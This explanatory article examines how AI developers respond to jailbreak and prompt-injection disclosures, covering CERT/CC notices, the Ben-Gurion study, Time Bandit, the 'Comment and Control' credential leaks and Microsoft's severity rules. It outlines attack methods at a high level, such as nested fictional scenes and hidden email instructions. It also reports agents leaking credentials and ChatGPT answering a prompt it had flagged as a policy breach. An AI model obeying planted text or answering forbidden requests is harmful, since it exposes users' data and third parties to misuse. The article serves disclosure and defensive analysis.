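# How AI Developers Respond in Public to Jailbreak Reports and Security Incidents

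## What is a security report about an AI system, and how is one normally handled?

A security report about an AI system is a message telling its developer that someone can make the system do something it should not. The sender may be a professional tester, an academic, a customer or a hobbyist. The problems range in severity from a chatbot breaking its developer's rules to an assistant giving one user's files to another. Software companies have dealt with leaks of user data for decades and have a routine for them. Chatbots that break rules are a newer problem, and the large AI developers (Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) disagree on whether the old routine covers it. In May 2025 Microsoft answered a report of this newer kind with a link to a blog post. Whether that was a normal answer depends on what the sender had reported and how companies usually handle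 such reports.

### The basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Suppose a company sells a homework tutor that is set to refuse to give final answers. A pupil asks it for a play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the tutor writes the play with the answers included. If the same trick also gets the tutor to write whole essays, tell rude jokes and do most other things it is meant to refuse, the pupil has a universal jailbreak. If the trick also works on other companies' models, the jailbreak is cross-vendor.

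Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material an AI system reads, such as an email or web page, which the system then follows against its user's interest. For example, someone could send an email with a line of white text on a white background telling any AI assistant to end its summary with a pancake recipe. When the recipient asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant adds the recipe. In a real case, *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, from the security company Tenable, showed that a coding assistant would obey instructions placed in the name of a file. Unlike a jailbreak, in which the user seeks output the developer has forbidden, prompt injection is an attack on the user.

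Terminology varies, which causes some of the confusion later on. Microsoft uses "direct prompt override" for user input that pushes a system to ignore its rules, and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that sit in outside content, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security. Suppose a shopping-list app gives each list a web address ending in a number, and anyone who changes the number can open a stranger's list. A security incident is an event in which systems or data are accessed, exposed or damaged without permission, such as when someone changes the number and reads a stranger's list. A vulnerability can exist for years without leading to an incident. Incidents can also happen without a software flaw, for example when someone uses a password left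 on a sticky note.

### A security flaw or a content problem?

The pancake email is easy to classify as a security problem, because an outsider could replace the recipe with an instruction to forward the inbox and then read private mail. The homework tutor is harder to classify because it broke a rule but didn't expose anyone's data.

Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends on the definition. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability broadly, as any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The guide comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes vulnerability reports between finders and companies. A jailbreak fits this definition if a model's list of refusals is a security policy. The traditional definition is narrower and requires damage to confidentiality,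 integrity or availability, meaning that someone read, altered or blocked something they should not have. Under that definition, the tutor's bad behaviour is not a security failure.

In April 2025 CERT/CC published a formal notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, about two jailbreaks that worked, with almost the same wording, on chatbots from several companies. In the first, the user asked the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it, where the usual rules no longer seemed to apply. In the second, the user asked the model how it should *not* reply to a request, then alternated between ordinary and forbidden questions. The notice lists eight affected services for the first jailbreak and seven for the second. It rates the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but treats their success on nearly every service as a sign of a systemic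 weakness that raises the risk.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, disagreed. The example it had received seemed to show the chatbot revealing its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and some internal parameters. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so no information had leaked and this was "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability. Neither side disputed that the trick got around the model's restrictions. If the system prompt had been real, DeepSeek's reasoning would have supported treating the report more as a security issue. The notice's text still names DeepSeek as affected, but its vendor table marks the company "Not Affected" by the first jailbreak.

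*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, describes a similar split among researchers. Some consider AI flaws special because they exploit rules a model has inferred from data, not instructions a programmer wrote. Others look only at the outcome, so they consider a command that leaks sensitive data a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. Vendors' policies mostly judge flaws by outcome. Piao and colleagues found prompt injection in scope at a rate of 71% and jailbreaking at 27%, though only 18% of vendors mentioned AI risks at all. Microsoft likewise rates a manipulated model response by its security impact and assesses content issues separately.

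The outcome test works well for prompt injection, but it misses severe jailbreaks because they harm people outside the system, not the system's own data. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats jailbreaks in general as AI's equivalent of exploiting a vulnerability. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes a position between these two. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a flaw is a security vulnerability if nearly everyone agrees it is undesirable, malicious actors could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific, feasible fix exists. Universal jailbreaks generally qualify. Transluce classes most other misbehaviour, such as flattery or hate speech, as "behavioral flaws" and decides case by case whether to warn the developer first. Developers are most likely to contest the condition that a feasible fix exists.

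### From report to advisory

Security researchers normally report flaws that everyone accepts as vulnerabilities through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. They tell the vendor first, allow a limited time for a fix, then publish. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, and Japanese, Dutch and British partners set out the steps in July 2026 in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. The guide gives best practice, so it provides a standard for judging companies but doesn't show what they all do.

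A security report starts with a finder, who discovers the flaw, and a reporter, who tells the vendor. They are usually the same person. A good report has a summary, a minimal demonstration (a "proof of concept") and an assessment of the impact. CISA wants vendors to receive reports through a dedicated channel, because customer support may overlook or undervalue them. It also wants vendors to reply to the reporter within a set period, such as two or three business days.

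Staff then triage the report by checking whether it is accurate, whether they already know of the flaw, and whether it puts users at risk. This is harder with AI systems because the same input does not always produce the same output. Tenable warned in its notice that the file-name trick did not work on every attempt. A vendor that tried such a trick once and saw it fail could close the report in good faith.

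If the flaw is real, the vendor rates its severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which estimates the technical impact and the likelihood of exploitation. The rating determines how soon engineers get to the problem, and people who report bugs often dispute it. Piao and colleagues list these disputes among reporters' persistent complaints, along with slow replies and thin feedback. Ratings can also mislead when staff assess each flaw separately. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant that combined three weaknesses, none of them very worrying by itself. Together they let an attacker steal data, and Microsoft rated the chain critical, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain Turns the AI Assistant Into a Data Theft Partner*.

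The reporter and the vendor keep the flaw secret while engineers work on a fix. This period is called the embargo, and they can negotiate its length within limits set by custom and law. A longer embargo has its own risks, because attackers may find the same flaw independently, and each additional party who knows about it makes a leak more likely. CISA recommends that the vendor share the fix with the reporter, who can check that it works, and that developers look for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in their products.

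The flaw then gets a CVE, a public identification number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Authorised bodies issue the numbers, and large vendors are often among them. Microsoft gave the Copilot chain the number CVE-2026-42824 and released a patch. Finally, the vendor publishes an advisory, its formal public notice of the vulnerability. According to CISA's list, the advisory should describe the flaw and its root cause, name the affected products and versions, give a severity score and the remedy, and state whether anyone has already exploited the flaw. It also credits the reporter, if the reporter agrees.

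Some vendors fix flaws without telling anyone. CISA advises against these silent fixes, and the usual reason given is that customers are much less likely to install a patch they have not heard about. That reason is much weaker for a hosted chatbot, because the company runs the system itself and a fix reaches every user at once without anyone installing it. Publishing fixes would still let outsiders see how often safeguards fail and how quickly companies repair them, but a company can neglect this without any customer noticing.

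### When several companies share a flaw

A reporter who finds a flaw in eight companies' products would have to run eight of these processes at once, each with its own contacts and timetable, which is one reason to bring in a coordinator. CERT/CC's *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator* lists others: an inexperienced reporter, a shortage of time, or a dispute with the vendor.

CERT/CC first decides whether to take the case, and may turn down a valid report because the severity is low or its staff are busy. If it accepts, it contacts the vendors. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes after 45 days by default, whether or not a patch exists, but it can shorten or extend that period. CERT/CC says vendors and the reporter typically see a draft one to two weeks before publication. If a vendor never answers, CERT/CC sends a reminder and publishes anyway. It prints vendors' statements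 even when they contradict its own assessment, which is why the notice includes DeepSeek's objection. The reporter doesn't control CERT/CC's process but remains free to publish the information at any time.

The 2025 jailbreak notice shows some problems with the process. CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X, then listed as the vendor of the Grok chatbot, on 8 April. It published the notice on 25 April, so the first group had 50 days' warning and X had 17. The notice lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks, but its vendor table has no entry for Microsoft, so it is unclear whether CERT/CC contacted the company. According to the notice, CERT/CC received no statement from six of the seven vendors in the table. A coordinator can question every vendor at the same time and publish which ones did not respond, but it cannot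 force them to answer.

### Money, legal protection and secrecy

Any company can accept reports without paying for them. A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports within a published scope. Researchers can see from the scope what the company will pay for and, by omission, what it would rather not discuss there.

Safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its testing rules. Without permission, testing a system can break anti-hacking laws. In CISA's sample wording, the supplier treats good-faith research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action". The promise covers only what the policy covers. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that trying to extract harmful output breaches developers' usage policies, while security programmes often explicitly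 exclude jailbreaks. Someone testing for jailbreaks may therefore be breaking the rules without clear protection.

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract to keep findings secret. Companies have a fair reason to want one, since a criminal could use a working jailbreak before it is fixed, but a temporary embargo already covers that period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some AI bounty agreements have no end date and cover even problems the company has fixed. Both have a stake in the issue, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers. But CISA takes a similar position and tells vendors to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements.

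### Private and public responses

A company responds privately to the person who reported the flaw, and publicly to the press, its customers or everyone. The two responses can be completely different. A vendor may thank the person, fix the problem within a week and publish nothing, or it may give a newspaper a confident statement while leaving the person's emails unanswered. Outsiders mostly learn about private responses from people who were disappointed by them. This biases the available accounts toward bad experiences, because someone who got a prompt and courteous reply has less reason to write about it.

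Public silence is the least informative response, because the company may have ignored the report, may still be investigating or may have already fixed the flaw. According to the 2025 notice, various vendors provided statements and altered their services, but its table contains only one statement. Some companies may have acted without commenting, but the notice does not identify them.

An automated reply to a report is private unless the reporter shares it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included partly redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated response. An outsider can conclude from this that the address works, but cannot tell whether a person read the message.

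A link to an existing page gives the reader more information, though mainly about policy. It shows how the company has categorized the report and what the company says about that category in general. If the page is older than the report, it cannot show whether the company reproduced the flaw or changed anything because of the report.

A company that issues a press statement at least addresses the case at hand. In a few sentences to CERT/CC, for example, DeepSeek said how it classified the issue and why, and made a general promise to keep improving protection. Readers can dispute the reason, but they can't check the promise because it includes no date or measure.

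Advisories make claims about a flaw easier to check, because a vendor's advisory commits it to specific facts about versions, severity and remedy, and the CVE number lets others find and compare every account of the same flaw. Those who find flaws publish advisories too. Tenable's names the underlying model and the exact versions of the assistant, code editor and operating system it used, which is enough for someone else to try to repeat the test.

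A full incident report covers an event that has already happened. Readers expect it to give a timeline and explain how the intruder got in, which systems and data were affected, how the company noticed and what it has changed since. It can reveal more about a company's security than anything else the company publishes, but the company holds nearly all the evidence. Outsiders can test the report best when a second party, such as the organisation whose systems were entered, publishes its own account of the same events.

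## Who answered when the same jailbreak was reported to several companies?

The report behind Microsoft's link came from a team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel. In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) announced a universal jailbreak that got leading chatbots to answer almost any question, including questions about how to commit crimes. Someone had posted the main idea on Reddit more than seven months earlier, and the posted version still worked on many leading models when the researchers tried it. They then built a more general version, which worked on nearly every model they tested.

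Fire and colleagues reported the jailbreak to several providers through bug bounty programmes and direct messages. Several companies never replied. Others answered that such problems fell outside the scope of their bounty programmes and suggested another channel. The researchers call the response underwhelming, but they do not mention whether they tried the other channels. If they did not, the people who work on jailbreaks at those companies may never have seen the report.

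Ben-Gurion University's news item about the study, *Proceed with Caution*, gives a different account of the replies from the paper's. It reports that only one major company failed to respond and that the others dismissed the jailbreak as non-critical. The discrepancy may only reflect loose wording, but these two accounts are the only record of what the companies told the researchers. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the companies gave an administrative answer, asking for the report to be sent to another address, or made a judgement about the jailbreak's danger. The accounts also differ on the results, since Fire told the university that every model had produced illicit answers, while the paper reports that nearly every model did.

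Fire and colleagues do not name the companies they contacted or the models they tested, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether Microsoft received a report. They also give no dates, so the paper does not show how long the companies had to respond. CERT/CC, for comparison, allows 45 days by default. The researchers also withheld the method, which was a reasonable precaution while the attack still worked, but without it nobody else can repeat the test to confirm the original result or check whether a company has since fixed the problem.

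### The Guardian's enquiries

Ian Sample reported on the study in the Guardian on 21 May 2025 and asked the large developers for comment. OpenAI pointed to its o1 model, and Microsoft sent a link to a blog. The article contains no reply from Meta, Google or Anthropic. These replies to a newspaper do not show what, if anything, the companies had told the researchers.

OpenAI's response at least had some technical content. Its o1 model, launched in December 2024, can reason about the company's safety policies while it works out an answer, which should in theory make it harder to jailbreak. But OpenAI offered this as a reason to expect better results and did not present a test of this jailbreak. Fire and colleagues published no figures for o1 or any other named model, and they cite another universal jailbreak, from April 2025, that also got past advanced reasoning models.

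Even so, the argument about o1 seems to have helped OpenAI in the press. Tech.co's *Study* (2025), a write-up from the same day, described o1 as hypothetically less vulnerable and concluded that other companies were "simply not doing enough". No published comparison supported this ranking.

The missing replies are hard to interpret because Sample's readers do not know how long the companies had to answer. A press office may get a few hours' notice, and a specific answer requires someone to find the original report and ask an engineer about it. The way a story describes a company's silence can also matter. For an earlier story, *Jailbroken AI Chatbots Can Jailbreak Other Chatbots*, Scientific American asked three developers about a study in which one chatbot wrote jailbreaks for others. OpenAI declined to comment, while Anthropic and the team behind the open-source chatbot Vicuna "had not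 responded at the time of publication". OpenAI had evidently read the question and decided not to answer it, whereas the other two might have answered after the story ran.

Landymore's later article on the Ben-Gurion study, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, repeated the researchers' account of the private replies but added no account from the companies. The rest of the headline says the companies "Don't Care", but a few unanswered messages are not enough to show that.

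### The page Microsoft probably linked to

Microsoft most likely sent Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, a feature published on its news site on 3 December 2024. The feature explains to general readers how the company protects its AI products. This identification is inferred from the subject and date, which both fit. Microsoft has published other posts on related subjects, and if it sent one of those, some of the criticisms below may not apply.

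Ho gives the example of a jailbreak in which someone coaxes a customer service tool into producing offensive content. To counter such attacks, she writes, developers who build on Microsoft's cloud service can use Prompt Shields, a model that detects and blocks malicious prompts, and can run simulated attacks to measure how easily their applications fail. Microsoft also employs a "red team" to attack its products and runs bounty programmes for outsiders. Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager, told Ho, "We stay on top of emerging threats by inviting people to attack us."

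Ho does not address the Ben-Gurion finding, discuss any particular jailbreak, report how Microsoft's Copilot assistant performs against one, or mention a fix. She does not mention the Reddit post, which was already at least six weeks old when her article came out. She could not have discussed the researchers' own version, which they announced more than five months after her article.

The date is also a problem. The researchers complained that a publicly known attack still worked. If they tested Copilot, the safeguards in Ho's article were probably already running when the jailbreak succeeded, so listing them does not answer the complaint. If they did not test Copilot, Microsoft could have told the Guardian that it knew of no report about its products. Either way, one sentence saying whether Microsoft had received and tried the jailbreak would have been more useful than the link.

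The article gives a clue to why Microsoft might not have considered the matter urgent. Ho writes that indirect attacks (the prompt injections of the previous section) carry a greater risk than jailbreaks because they can let outsiders reach privileged information, and the Microsoft research she describes is also about indirect attacks. Similarly, the Ben-Gurion team said most of the companies regarded jailbreaks as minor compared with privacy breaches and software bugs. Microsoft may therefore have had a considered position in mind when it sent the link, though the Guardian's readers would have had to infer it.

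Microsoft also had reason to expect questions about jailbreaks that spring. CERT/CC's April notice covered Copilot. Landymore mentions another universal jailbreak, found shortly before the Ben-Gurion paper, that worked on Copilot and on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Other reports that went to several companies

One other group of academics had even less success than the Ben-Gurion team. Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) reported the jailbreak in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* to OpenAI and Google in December 2023 and to DeepSeek in June 2025, but received no formal acknowledgement or response from any of them. Unlike the Ben-Gurion team, they name the companies and give the month of each report, so readers can check how much time each company had. OpenAI and Google had at most a month before the first version of the paper came out, but about two years before the researchers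 presented an extended version at a conference in February 2026.

Reports that went through a coordinator got more of a response. In December 2024 CERT/CC told OpenAI about "Time Bandit", a jailbreak of ChatGPT, and published a notice 45 days later. Dave Kuszmar, who found the jailbreak, had already tried to contact OpenAI himself. According to Heise's *ChatGPT*, which relied on the news site BleepingComputer, the company referred him to Bugcrowd, an outside platform for vulnerability reports, and the FBI and other US authorities showed no interest.

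*ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), reported that OpenAI had mitigated the problem. CERT/CC had also reproduced the jailbreak several times in a row, so readers did not have to choose between Kuszmar's word and OpenAI's. In these tests, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt, told the user that it broke the usage policies, and then answered it anyway.

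CERT/CC quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked the reporter and said the company was constantly working to make its models "safer and more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks". The reply was polite but very general, and gave no details of what OpenAI changed. Anyone who checked only the notice's section for vendors' statements would have missed it, because OpenAI's entry there reads "We have not received a statement from the vendor."

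The same sentence appears beside six companies in CERT/CC's April 2025 notice. Given the Time Bandit notice, it is risky to conclude from this that the companies said nothing, particularly since CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements. CERT/CC printed a statement from DeepSeek, which had answered within three weeks. Three months later, Collu and colleagues wrote to DeepSeek about a different jailbreak and got no response. A coordinator that will publish with or without a reply may be harder to ignore than a group of academics, but two reports to one company are not enough to establish this.

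A disclosure from before ChatGPT allows a fairer comparison between AI suppliers and ordinary software companies. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, found two related flaws in how computers handle text, one affecting tools for writing software and the other affecting AI systems that process language. They reported the flaws to nineteen suppliers of software tools and four suppliers of language AI. *Talking Trojan* (2022) treats the episode as a natural experiment, because the same people reported similar problems to different kinds of organisation at about the same time.

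Most of the affected software teams took action, though some needed prodding, according to *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. Of the four AI suppliers, only Google had done anything by the time the researchers gave a talk on it, and they later heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. Four suppliers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the flaw was not a jailbreak. The software companies were not all quick either. In iTnews' *Most programming languages vulnerable to Trojan Source attack*, the researchers said that only about half of the maintainers they contacted about compilers (programs that turn source code into working software) were preparing patches or had promised to.

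Boucher and Anderson also describe how much work it takes to report one flaw to many companies. One company uses a web form, another uses an outside bounty platform, others prefer email, and government coordinators have their own platforms. In a separate Light Blue Touchpaper post, also called *Talking Trojan* (2022), they warn that bounty programmes and shared disclosure platforms may have conflicting incentives. They ask other researchers to publish how they handled their disclosures so that people can compare them. The Ben-Gurion paper's single paragraph on the subject has too little detail for such a comparison.

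### Three companies that paid and said nothing

The clearest contrast between private and public responses comes from a 2026 prompt injection case. The security engineer Aonan Guan, working with researchers at Johns Hopkins University, found that he could hijack AI agents that read material on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The hijacked agents, which came from Anthropic, Google and GitHub itself, leaked credentials, the digital keys that give access to other systems. Guan named the attack "Comment and Control".

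SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub all confirmed Guan's findings and paid him. Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could steal more sensitive data. Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, both critical, and paid $100. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first called the problem a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March 2026. It told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

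None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. They also did not answer questions from the technology site The Register, which broke the story in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026). Anthropic did add a warning to its documentation that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on contributions they trust. The warning helps people who read that page, but it does not alert existing users as an advisory would.

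The companies were probably more willing to engage because Guan had found a prompt injection that exposed credentials. Most vendors use an outcome test that counts this as a security flaw but usually excludes jailbreaks. The contrast with the Ben-Gurion case may therefore reflect the kind of flaw more than how seriously these companies take outside reports. But the kind of flaw does not explain why they published nothing, since vendors do issue CVEs for flaws in AI products, as Microsoft did for the Copilot attack that Varonis reported in 2026.

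The table sets out the known responses. "None known" means only that the published accounts do not mention one.

| Report | Told in advance | Replied privately | Replied publicly | Vendor's own advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge language-AI flaw | Four suppliers | Not stated; Google acted, and Microsoft later began a fix | None known | None known |
| "Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde" jailbreak, 2023–2025 | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek | None | None known | None known |
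| "Time Bandit", 2024–2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI, with a referral to Bugcrowd | OpenAI, through the coordinator's notice | None known |
| Two cross-vendor jailbreaks, April 2025 | Seven vendors, not including Microsoft in the published list | Various unnamed vendors gave CERT/CC statements and altered their services | DeepSeek, through the coordinator's notice | None known |
| Ben-Gurion jailbreak, May 2025 | Several unnamed providers | Some, unnamed | OpenAI and Microsoft, to the Guardian | None known |
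| "Comment and Control", 2025–2026 | Anthropic, Google, GitHub | All three | None to The Register; Anthropic amended its documentation | None |

No company has a consistent record across these cases. OpenAI referred Kuszmar to another platform, gave CERT/CC a statement about the same jailbreak, and did not answer Collu and colleagues. It declined to comment to Scientific American but gave the Guardian an argument about o1. Google was the first AI supplier to act on the Cambridge report and paid Guan the most, yet it ignored Collu and colleagues, and the Guardian's article includes no reply from it. How a company responds seems to depend heavily on who contacts it, through which channel, and about what kind of flaw.

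This makes it hard to rank the companies on the Ben-Gurion case alone. Microsoft gave the Guardian a link to a general article, which is only slightly more than Google, Meta or Anthropic are known to have given it. In Guan's case, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub engaged with the finding and paid for it, but gave the press nothing.

### What silence is evidence of

The Comment and Control case shows that a company can stay silent in public while responding privately and making at least some repairs. SecurityWeek later added Guan's account that Google had given its agent extra instructions meant to keep it from obeying planted text, and that Anthropic had blocked one of the tools its agent could use. Guan considered both changes superficial because the agents kept broad powers they did not need, although he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. Before he spoke to reporters, an outsider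 could have concluded that the companies had ignored him. Any company that did not answer the Guardian could also have responded privately to the report it received.

Repeated tests are better evidence of whether a company has fixed a jailbreak than its replies or, in OpenAI's case, its failure to write back. Collu and colleagues got forbidden answers to 38 of 40 questions from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model. When they later automated the attack and tried each question 20 times, they got at least one forbidden answer to each of the 40 questions from GPT-4.1-mini, a much newer OpenAI model. The two figures are not directly comparable because of the extra attempts, but they show that whatever OpenAI did after December 2023, it had not eliminated this kind of jailbreak.

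Fire and colleagues similarly found that the Reddit method still worked on many models after more than seven months in public. This is a stronger criticism of the developers than the unanswered messages, because it does not depend on who read which email. But the finding predates the researchers' warning to the companies, and they do not report testing the models again afterwards, so their work cannot show whether any company fixed the problem after being warned.

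Some models cannot be completely fixed. Fire and colleagues point out that once people have downloaded an openly released model, no company can update their copies. Meta's Llama models are openly released. Meta could make its next release more resistant and improve the chatbot it runs itself, but a jailbreak that works on an existing copy of Llama will keep working on it. Meta could have explained this to readers in a reply to the Guardian.

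Silence can also do harm after a company has fixed a flaw. Some users of the GitHub agents keep their systems on one version, a common way to prevent unexpected changes, so they do not receive later fixes automatically. Guan told Lyons he knew for certain that some of them were on a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, he said, "those users may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack". A CVE would have let the scanning software that many organisations run flag the old versions.

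## How does Microsoft decide which reports about its AI products count?

Microsoft publishes the rules it uses to judge reports about its AI products. If an attacker can take another person's data or act in that person's name, the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) treats the report as a security matter, may pay the person who reported it, and publishes an advisory in the most serious cases. If the attacker can only change what the model writes, MSRC treats the report as a content issue and gives it no severity rating. Most jailbreaks, including the Ben-Gurion team's, are content issues under these rules.

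### Sending a report to MSRC

Microsoft's rules for a bounty event in February and March 2026 set out how to report a problem in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of the assistant that organisations connect to their email and files. The tester first types a command in the chat to get the conversation's ID, then clicks the thumbs-down button and enters "MSRC report" and the ID in the feedback box. Next, the tester files the full report through MSRC's Researcher Portal, under the product heading "Copilot, AI+ML, and LLMs". The report must describe the vulnerability and explain how the tester expected Copilot to behave. The ID presumably lets MSRC staff look up what Copilot did, even if they cannot reproduce it.

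Reporters submit content problems through the same portal and select "AI derived harm" as the security impact. This improves on Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), which told researchers to send out-of-scope findings to each product's ordinary feedback channel, like any other non-security bug. The Ben-Gurion team wrote to companies between these two arrangements and may not have had the newer option.

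Microsoft assesses content reports under its Responsible AI principles, but its severity classification has no levels or worked examples for them. As a result, someone who finds the right form for reporting a jailbreak still can't tell how serious MSRC would consider it.

### The severity classification

Microsoft's classification for AI systems has three categories. The first, inference manipulation, covers attacks on a model's individual answers. It includes prompt injection and "input perturbation", which means making a small change to an input so that the model gets it wrong, such as altering a photo so that an image classifier mislabels it. Severity depends on what the attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf without the victim clicking anything, and Important,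 the next level down, if the victim has to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence the output, the flaw is a "content-related issue".

Model manipulation means tampering with a model during training, for example by adding poisoned records to its data so that a certain phrase later triggers bad behaviour. Microsoft rates this Critical if the finished model makes decisions that affect other people or shows them content, and Low if it affects only the attacker.

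The last category, inferential information disclosure, covers attacks that use a model's answers to work out something secret. Microsoft rates these attacks by how sensitive the secret is, using the data classes from its older severity scale for online services. Copying a confidential model through its answers is Critical, extracting another user's confidential messages is Important, and copying a public model is Low. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope, no matter how sensitive the prompt is.

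Microsoft treats altered content inconsistently. It rates a flaw Critical if an attacker poisons a model and the model shows other users altered content, but calls it a content issue if the attacker gets the same content in front of another user through prompt injection. The reason may be scale, since a poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it while an injected email affects one conversation, but Microsoft gives no reason in the classification.

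Microsoft used to take a broader view of prompt injection. In 2023 it said that an injected command was a vulnerability if it made a model perform a completely different task, and that manipulated answers were more severe if they were shown directly to other users. It said the severity of a leaked system prompt depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Much as it does now, Microsoft considered a manipulated answer out of scope if it was shown only to the attacker, so an ordinary jailbreak has never counted.

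### One injected instruction, two ratings

Suppose a stranger sends an accountant an email with a hidden instruction. When she asks Copilot to summarise her unread mail, it reads the instruction along with the rest of the mail.

In the first version, the instruction tells Copilot to write like a pirate, and she gets a summary in that style. A stranger has controlled her assistant, but no data has left her account and Copilot has taken no action in her name. MSRC would class this as a content issue.

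In the second version, the instruction is for Copilot to send her client list to the stranger's server. Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if this happens without a click, and Important if she first has to click a link in the summary. Copilot made the same mistake in both versions by treating a stranger's text as an instruction, and the rating depends entirely on what that mistake allowed.

This approach is practical for MSRC because staff can check whether data left an account and engineers can block the route it took, whereas nobody knows how to make a language model ignore every planted instruction. But it handles some harmful cases badly. The stranger's instruction could tell Copilot to change the bank account number when it summarises an invoice. No data leaves and Copilot only writes text, so the classification's wording makes this a content issue, even if the accountant then pays the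 wrong person.

MSRC might rate the invoice attack more severely in practice. Microsoft describes the classification as guidelines and reserves discretion over how to classify anything the document does not cover. In June 2026, Microsoft published an advisory for a "tampering" vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, CVE-2026-42895. Its CVSS entry lists no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity, meaning an attacker could alter something but not read it. The CVSS score was 6.5, which is medium, but Microsoft rated the flaw Critical. The advisory does not specify what an attacker could alter. It may have been the user's files, which would fit the rule on privileged actions, or Copilot's answers, which would not.

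### What the Copilot bounty pays for

Microsoft's bounty rules also filter reports by severity. At the invitation-only 2026 event, MSRC paid for Critical and Important flaws but not for Moderate or Low ones. Awards ranged from $250 to $30,000. A high-quality report of Critical inference manipulation earned $8,000, compared with $30,000 for code injection, in which an attacker makes a system run the attacker's own code. A report that fits several types gets only the highest of the applicable awards, so a prompt injection that leads to a more serious flaw can earn more than $8,000.

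Microsoft's standing Copilot bounty offered $100 to $30,000 in December 2025 and also required a demonstrated security impact. Earlier that year, Microsoft had started using its online-services scale alongside its AI one to judge severity (*Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program*, 2025). Microsoft (2026) announced in October that it would assess reports as "Complete" or "Not Complete" across its bounty programmes, which may affect the quality levels used at the event.

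The event's exclusions would have ruled out the Ben-Gurion report on several grounds. They covered prompt injection with no security impact on anyone except the attacker, and anything the wider security community already knew about, which probably included the Reddit post behind the team's jailbreak.

Another exclusion covers "patterns or categories" of vulnerability for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations. This is reasonable, since a company working on a general fix does not want to pay separately for every example of the problem. But prompt injection is such a category, and only Microsoft knows what it is investigating, so a researcher could follow every published rule and still not know in advance whether a report would earn anything. Microsoft can also reject a submission at its sole discretion.

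The rules are less clear about dangerous content. They exclude content that appears "inaccurate, factually incorrect, or offensive", but people usually worry that a jailbroken model will give accurate instructions for a crime. A report of such instructions probably wouldn't count anyway, because nobody else's data is at risk.

### When customers hear about a cloud flaw

Customers usually don't need to do anything when a company fixes a cloud service such as Copilot, as Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) explains. For years cloud companies kept quiet about such fixes because they thought customers with nothing to install had no need to know.

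Microsoft changed its position in June 2024, when Lisa Olson, a programme manager, announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that the company would issue CVEs for critical cloud vulnerabilities whether or not customers had to act. She cited new rules for the organisations that assign CVE numbers, under which a company should disclose a vulnerability if it could cause significant harm or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by someone else. Microsoft also added a column to its public list of vulnerabilities showing whether customers need to do anything, so that administrators can filter out those that require no action.

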